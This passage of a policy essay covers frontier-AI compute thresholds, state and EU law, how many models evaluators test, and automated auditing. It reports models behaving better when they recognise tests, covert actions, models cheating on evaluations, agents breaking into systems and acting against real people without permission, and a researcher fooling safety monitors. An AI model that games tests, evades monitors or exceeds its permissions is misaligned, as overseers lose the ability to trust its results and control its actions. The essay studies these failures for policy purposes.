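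When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though the provider might be the consortium itself, depending on the case. The Act also requires the release to be "in the course of a commercial activity", but the guidelines do not explain how this applies to volunteers.

Somebody who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A modifier who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties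 for such models, including evaluation. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this large.

Providers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research or requires further permission above a certain number of users. Pluralis plans a model that its contributors would own together and charge others to use, which would not qualify either. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so making a large model free doesn't remove the duty to test it.

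### California, New York and Illinois

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Californian act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model and uses, or intends to use, that much computing power for it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

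The act requires a smaller frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but not to test the model. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Each developer chooses its own methods, so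 two compliant developers may test very different things.

The act disregards the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form outside a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception because an earlier AI model gives the same dangerous advice. This is stricter than a test of marginal risk, which would probably excuse the developer's model.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million. It defined large developers partly by total compute spending of over $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this spending test with California's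 revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final act covers the same models as California's law, whose definition has no separate clause for distillation.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The act goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement takes effect in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act but does not test its models for danger. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped a promised evaluation, but might not reveal that an evaluation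 it ran could not have found the hazard.

### Reasons for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the best first filter for finding models that need a closer look. It is easy to calculate and gives a rough guide to a model's ability before training. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold spares small developers this scrutiny.

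Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should use training compute to decide whom to question and which models to evaluate, and then choose safeguards based on the results rather than on compute alone. They concede that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous, and want other rules to cover those.

They disagree with the EU's way of counting and would count only pretraining, because researchers established the scaling laws for pretraining and because many people repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they mention for a large model is 14%. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Leaving out fine-tuning therefore hardly changes the compute figure, but it may leave out much of what makes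 a model capable.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because over time they let models with a given ability fall below a fixed threshold. Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual and that regulators can update the numbers. The speed of the change depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, estimates of which are disputed.

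Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower thresholds over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise them. Evaluators may learn that models just above a threshold are fairly harmless, and as training gets cheaper, the threshold will cover developers who can't easily afford to comply. Lowering the threshold would keep models with a dangerous ability covered, while raising it would keep the number of evaluations manageable. No single threshold can do both if the ability needs less compute every year and more developers have enough compute to produce it.

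The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold, but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. In SB 53, the California legislature declared that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

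### Compute, dollars and revenue

Falling costs affect thresholds differently depending on their unit. The Commission's guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 chip and an assumed training speed of half that. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 56 million chip-hours and cost roughly $112 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, the same run will cost about $56 million in two years and $28 million in four.

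A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the run however cheap it becomes. The first version of the RAISE Act also required a compute cost above $100 million, so it would have stopped covering the run after about four months. A fixed dollar threshold works like a compute threshold that rises by 41% a year. It keeps small developers out of scope, but the cost of reaching a given ability also falls below it sooner. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for that ability sixfold each year, its cost falls about 8.5-fold a year. An ability that first costs ten times the dollar threshold would then fall below it in 13 months, while one that first needs ten times a fixed compute threshold would take 15.

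The revenue threshold doesn't depend on the cost of training, so OpenAI can't escape it by training more efficiently. But revenue describes the developer rather than the model, and cheaper training mostly adds developers with little revenue. If a start-up with $50 million in sales trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it has to publish the model's release date but need not assess whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A company with $600 million in sales would need a risk framework for the same model, while a volunteer group with no revenue would have the lightest duties. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies the expense, since a laboratory with large revenue can more easily pay for specialists, but not as a way to find hazards.

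### Three examples

A training run over the internet that anyone can join, such as Covenant-72B with its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would probably produce a general-purpose model without systemic risk under EU law. If a company organised the run and released the model under its own name, the company is the most likely provider. With a suitable open licence, it would have to supply little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Nobody would have to test the model for danger unless the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model. The American acts would not apply, because their compute threshold is about 200 times what the run used. If nobody had organised the run, it would be unclear under the EU guidelines who the provider is.

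If ten organisations train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and each supplies a tenth, the model crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though each member's share is only 2 × 10^24. The provider, probably the coordinator, must notify the Commission and evaluate the model. If the consortium has no coordinator, its members could disagree about whether the consortium is the provider and who acts for it. They should settle this before training, since the notification deadline may come before the run begins. The members could also argue that their model is not among the most advanced, which is plausible in 2026 because Grok 4 probably took about 30 times as much compute. If the Commission agreed, the duty to evaluate the model would end.

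In the United States, this model would fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If the same ten members trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier model under California's definition, but no member would have used more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP itself. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate has the same wording. A court could treat the consortium as one person, or its coordinator as having used all the compute. On a narrower reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have any duties.

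California's test for a large developer also considers revenue, adding the developer's own to that of its affiliates, meaning persons who control it, whom it controls, or who share a controller with it. Ten independent companies with $100 million each in revenue are not affiliates merely because they cooperate, so they would probably not have a large developer's duties. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists the Empire AI consortium among New York's exceptions, along with academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

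For the third example, a small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model that has 400 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. To become a provider under the EU's one-third criterion, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Training on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about

6 × 400 billion × 3 million ≈ 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP

which is over a million times less. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The one-third criterion might identify modifications that make a model much more capable, but it misses small ones that change how the model behaves.

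The guidelines leave some doubt about such a case, because they call the criterion indicative and mention a significant change in systemic risk as a reason for becoming a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that developers become providers specifically when they exceed a third of the original compute. A small firm could reasonably rely on this. The firm may have other duties under the Act if it builds the model into a product, and the original developer still has to assess the original model. But the guidelines treat further development as part of a model's life only if the original provider does it or has it done, so it's unclear how far that provider must anticipate what unrelated parties will do.

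The American acts would not cover this base model. Even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations, California would not treat the small firm as a frontier developer, because the firm itself used very little compute. The original developer might have to report an incident involving the fine-tuned version. A memorandum by New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer filing such a report explain that it has limited knowledge of what happened. The text does not require anyone to test the modified model before release.

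In all three examples the regulator depends on developers to estimate and report their own compute, so somebody could also evade a threshold deliberately.

### A run that nobody owns

All these duties fall on a provider or developer whom the authorities can identify. Even New York's disclosure requirement relies on a model having an owner, since a large developer must renew its statement when the model's ownership changes, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Some projects aim for a peer-to-peer network, which would have no owner for the authorities to instruct. Kryś and colleagues explain that the machines in such a network would coordinate directly, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and reorganise and continue if one of them failed.

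Making every participant a provider would not solve the problem. Someone who lent a graphics card for a week may never have held the whole model and so could not test it. The threat of fines would deter people who joined for harmless reasons, but the EU's maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, would do little to deter a group whose members nobody can identify. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, but it would likewise need to know who the provider is.

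Kryś and colleagues argue that a government can still partly limit the use of an ordinary open-weight model, because running it for many users takes specialised chips that are mostly in large data centres. The government would lose this option if participants also ran the model together on their own machines. Developers of decentralised AI recognise the lack of an off-switch as a problem but have no clear solution.

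Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried about the largest training runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute. This argument works well for a company that divides a run among its own data centres. It applies less to a collective that stays behind the frontier but passes 10^25 FLOP with machines from many owners. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, needs less communication between chips and could make decentralised training harder to track.

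Under EU law, if a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and a company builds the model into a product there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Legislators could extend this rule to models whose developer nobody can identify. Regulators would then have a business to instruct, and that business would have to assess the model before selling the product. The rule would not cover people who download the weights for their own use, and the assessment would come too late to prevent the model's release.

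## Records of how many models are tested, and how well

Nobody publishes figures for coverage, the detection rate or the response rate for AI models in general. Three organisations do much of the independent testing, and their reports allow a rough estimate of coverage. Detection rates exist only for experiments in which researchers planted a hazard. The evidence on the response rate consists of individual cases, with no totals.

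### How many models the main evaluators test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government, tests leading models for abilities such as hacking and helping with dangerous chemistry and biology. By December 2025 it had evaluated over 30 models in about two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the department AISI belongs to, still gives the total as more than 30.

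Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. A model that CAISI evaluated twice may count twice in this total. The third organisation is METR, an American non-profit that studies how well AI systems can act on their own. Between March 2023 and April 2025, METR published nine reports on 11 models.

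| Evaluator | Reported output | Period | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 30 models | November 2023 to December 2025 | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year |
| CAISI | Over 40 evaluations | 2023 to May 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's staff, $10 million a year plus a loan |
| METR | Nine reports on 11 models | March 2023 to April 2025 | Donations, including a grant of about $17 million |

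Britain's AISI gets far more money than the American CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The estimates seem to differ because Transformer includes a $10 million loan spread over two years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026.

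AISI tested 30 models, or about 14 a year. Kumar and Manning estimate that developers release about 15 models a year with training runs at least a tenth the size of the largest, so AISI could have tested nearly all of these if it tested no others. This is hard to check because AISI shared most of its results only with governments and AI companies.

Coverage falls quickly below the frontier. Thirty models would be two-thirds of the 45 that Kumar and Manning expected to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. They would be at most 15% of the models that Epoch AI had counted above 10^23 FLOP by July of that year, and 0.02% of the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2026. AISI, CAISI and METR often test the same models, so adding their totals together would overstate coverage. Both AISI and METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for instance. A second evaluator can raise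 the detection rate for such a model but does not increase coverage.

Open-weight models are easier to obtain, since an evaluator can download one without asking. METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's involvement, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) adds Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. But these tests usually come too late to count as coverage in the sense used here. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and METR published its report on R1 in March.

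Evaluators depend on developers to share closed models voluntarily, and coverage of even the best-known companies can change within weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to reports described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British minister said that by October AISI was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

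CAISI has been unstable in other ways. The White House removed a new director in April 2026 after four days, and his successor resigned a few months later. By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Testing continued, as far as Transformer's two sources knew, but the centre stopped publishing its assessments, so smaller developers have less information about how their models compare with others.

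### What developers publish about their own tests

Developers do most testing themselves, and outsiders know about it only if the developers publish the results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four were xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek.

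Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which had published the least, were known at that time mainly for open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released. Open release doesn't have to mean publishing little. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss a month later, it had already tested maliciously fine-tuned versions, and METR had commented on its risk assessment.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Many agents run on another company's model, and their makers may consider that company's tests sufficient. But those tests can't cover what an agent does with tools and permissions its maker added later.

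Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of the many small developers who fine-tune models or pool their computers. The technical reports on Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B contain no evaluation for dangerous capabilities, but two reports are too few to generalize from. Developers may also run tests without publishing them, so the number of published tests is a lower limit on the number run. For small groups without specialist staff, the true number is probably not much higher.

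### What an evaluation costs

Evaluators rarely publish a price per model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. This includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and following the field. A limited version of the centre, with only basic evaluations, would cost $26 million. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so the $13.7 million would pay for around 39 people.

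If that $13.7 million had to cover the 32 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, it would allow about $430,000 for each. Spread over the roughly 70,000 new Qwen derivatives that appear in a year, it would allow less than $200 each. (Some of the money would go to following AI development abroad, so the real sums would be smaller.)

Tests that don't need human experts are much cheaper than those that do. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and others ran nine models through nine tests of programming, web use, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. However, these tests measured ordinary abilities, not whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

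Spending less on a test can also make it less sensitive. A model given more computing power per task can make more attempts and reason for longer, so it solves more tasks. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may therefore understate the danger of cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An evaluator with $4,400 could clear a model that would be dangerous in the hands of an attacker with $100,000.

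Some evaluations are slow regardless of budget. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience several weeks to carry out biological procedures, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. The results appeared in early 2026, after developers had replaced the models in the trial. Such a trial measures more directly than any automated test whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but few developers would delay a release for half a year to get the results.

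Developers seem to be giving testers less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had had six months. Stronger safeguards make casual misuse harder, but they also add to the time pressure because experts need longer to test them. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts took about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours for a model released six months later.

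### What tests miss

Nobody can calculate what share of hazards real evaluations catch, because the number they miss is unknown. But researchers have identified several reasons why tests miss hazards.

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deceiving people before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

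Some of the fall to 0.4% may come from the model getting better at recognizing tests, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher. In its written reasoning, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers changed what the reasoning said about being tested, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more frequent if it didn't.

Later that month, Anthropic's researchers tried a different method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the model's recognition that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Evaluators can use this method to estimate how much test awareness distorts a result, but only if they have access to the model's internals. A developer's own staff and testers of open-weight models have that access, but outside testers who can only send requests to a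 closed model don't.

A related problem is cheating, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that looks up an answer instead of solving the task scores higher than its skill warrants, which can raise a false alarm. Cheating can also hide what the model would have done if it had attempted the task properly. To tell whether a model cheated, evaluators have to read the records of each attempt, which IFP notes can run to hundreds of pages.

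The tasks may also be too easy. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The method works only if the model often fails some of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version METR published in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more.

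In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The following month it did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. The tests can still show that a model is above a given level, which is enough if models become dangerous at a horizon below 16 hours. If they become dangerous at a horizon of a week, a model below that threshold and a model above it could get the same result. METR's experience suggests that tests of the most capable models will need major updates much sooner than the many years IFP expects for most evaluations.

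Results also go out of date. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, says that no model had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests by December 2025. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI ran this test with some safety filters off and gave the agents access to the open internet, so the incident doesn't prove that the earlier tests had missed anything. But evaluators can't assume that clean results for one generation of models apply to the next.

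Detection is easiest when a single example proves the fault. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and its detection rate for that fault may be close to 100%. An evaluator trying to rule out a hidden aim, by contrast, would have to know how the model behaves in situations nobody has thought to test.

Companies can partly make up for missed hazards by monitoring a model after they start using it. A METR researcher tested such monitors by posing as a misbehaving AI, and could disable or fool them with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected these attempts almost immediately. METR concludes that current models, whose reasoning can be monitored, would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. Nobody can monitor all the copies of an open-weight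 model, so testing before release matters more for those models.

### What happens after a finding

AISI's tests have led to many corrections. Adam Beaumont, then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute had uncovered critical vulnerabilities and helped to fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it found dozens before release. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. But nobody publishes how many findings developers received and how many they acted on, so readers can't calculate a response rate even for the largest companies.

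A company can also withhold the whole model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI tested its model, found a hazard and acted on it before the public had access, which is how Chan and colleagues hoped oversight would work. OpenAI still has the model and can keep working on the problem.

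One such case doesn't mean that the response rate is high. When a company finds a hazard and releases the model anyway, outsiders may never learn of it. Decisions about a model may also have little to do with its tests. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before it went offline under US export controls in 2026, but Transformer reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision to take it offline. Neither the government nor the companies have to follow CAISI's advice.

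With an open-weight model, a developer's ability to act on test results depends on when the tests take place. OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, and could have cancelled it. After publication nobody can recall the copies, so the response rate for them is practically zero.

If OpenAI withholds a model because of a dangerous skill, other developers may still release the weights of a similarly skilled model within a year, unless their own tests also lead them to hold back. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

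### One company and one serious failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR published an independent investigation in August, with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI is among the richest AI developers and has more safety staff than almost any other, so a serious failure can happen without an anonymous collective or a large number of developers.

Occasional failures by a single developer don't refute Chan and colleagues' argument that numbers matter. As long as oversight is imperfect, we would expect such failures whether or not the argument is right.

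The incident does not support their argument either. It would if failures had become more frequent as the number of developers grew while the models' abilities and the quality of oversight stayed the same, but all of these have changed together. A small developer might have less computing power to cause such an accident, or weaker safeguards and so fail to notice one. A single case can't show which effect is larger.

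The incident does undermine the hope that limiting AI development to a few well-funded companies would be enough. It also shows that testing can itself cause harm, which the earlier formula for hazardous models leaves out. The break-in happened during a test, as did AISI's incident later that month. If many more organisations start testing models for hacking ability, some will isolate them less carefully than OpenAI or AISI tried to. A regulator that wants higher coverage would also have to ensure that the additional tests are safe.

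### Automated auditing

In 2023, Chan and colleagues considered automated evaluation preliminary, citing work by Ethan Perez and others in which language models wrote test questions for other language models. Newer tools also hold test conversations and judge the results.

Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A person describes in a sentence or two what to look for, such as whether a model would help conceal fraud at a company. An auditing model then invents a situation, plays the user, and makes up the output of any software the tested model tries to use. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A third model scores each conversation, and people read those with the most worrying scores. Anthropic tried the tool on 14 models with 111 such descriptions.

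The best way to validate an auditing tool is to hide a fault in a model and see whether the tool finds it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic did this with three kinds of agent:

- An investigator looked for the hidden aim of a model that they had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many investigators, the rate rose to 42%.
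- Another agent wrote a test for a behaviour that the researchers had named. In 88% of cases the test could tell a model with that behaviour from an ordinary one.
- A third held a large number of varied conversations and found seven out of ten planted behaviours.

The three figures differ mainly because the tasks differed. An agent does well when it knows what to look for but usually fails when it has to discover an unknown aim. Even the better figures may be too optimistic for real models, since faults planted by researchers could be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training. The same company also built the tools, the faults and the models.

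An example with invented numbers shows how much these rates matter. Suppose again that 10 of 100 new models are hazardous and that experts can examine only 18. The experts detect 80% of the hazardous models they examine, and developers respond to 90% of those detections. An automated tool first screens all 100 models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The experts examine every flagged model and fill any remaining places with models picked at random from the rest.

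| Share of hazardous models that the screening flags | Hazardous models stopped |
|---|---|
| No screening | 1.3 |
| 13% | 1.5 |
| 42% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 5.1 |

At 13%, the screening is hardly better than chance, because the tool flags hazardous models only slightly more often than harmless ones. At 70%, it would let the same experts stop about four times as many hazardous models. A regulator should ask how a tool was validated, and on which kinds of fault, before relying on it to choose which models experts examine.

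Automated audits have no standard price. If one cost about $4,400, like the nine ordinary tests described above, auditing one year's roughly 70,000 new Qwen derivatives would cost over $300 million, several times AISI's yearly budget. Auditing the roughly 560 models that newly enter the weekly most-downloaded lists each year would cost about $2.5 million, which even CAISI could afford. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who check the results.

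Fixed sets of questions are cheaper still, because experts write them once and software can then put them to any number of models. The company Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions secret because models do better on tests that have been widely distributed.

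CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts in their work, and it found large differences between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The share of hazardous models may therefore vary a good deal even among rich companies. The rates also depend on the instructions, and one of the test's designers says that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating.

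Automated tools share some of the weaknesses of human testing. An auditing model can invent situations that look artificial, and the tested model may notice. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on this in about 13% of conversations. An auditor that resembles the tested model may also overlook faults they share, since models tend to make correlated errors. An audit by conversation is a poor substitute for the slow trials that measure whether people can do something dangerous with a model's help.

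Automated auditing can therefore greatly raise coverage for faults that evaluators can describe in advance, such as cheating, weak refusals or the broad misalignment that sometimes follows fine-tuning. This would be a real gain for derived models, most of which nobody tests. It doesn't lower detection as long as experts continue to examine the most capable models themselves. If a regulator accepted an automated audit instead, detection would fall, because on the published figures the audit would miss a hidden aim more often than not.
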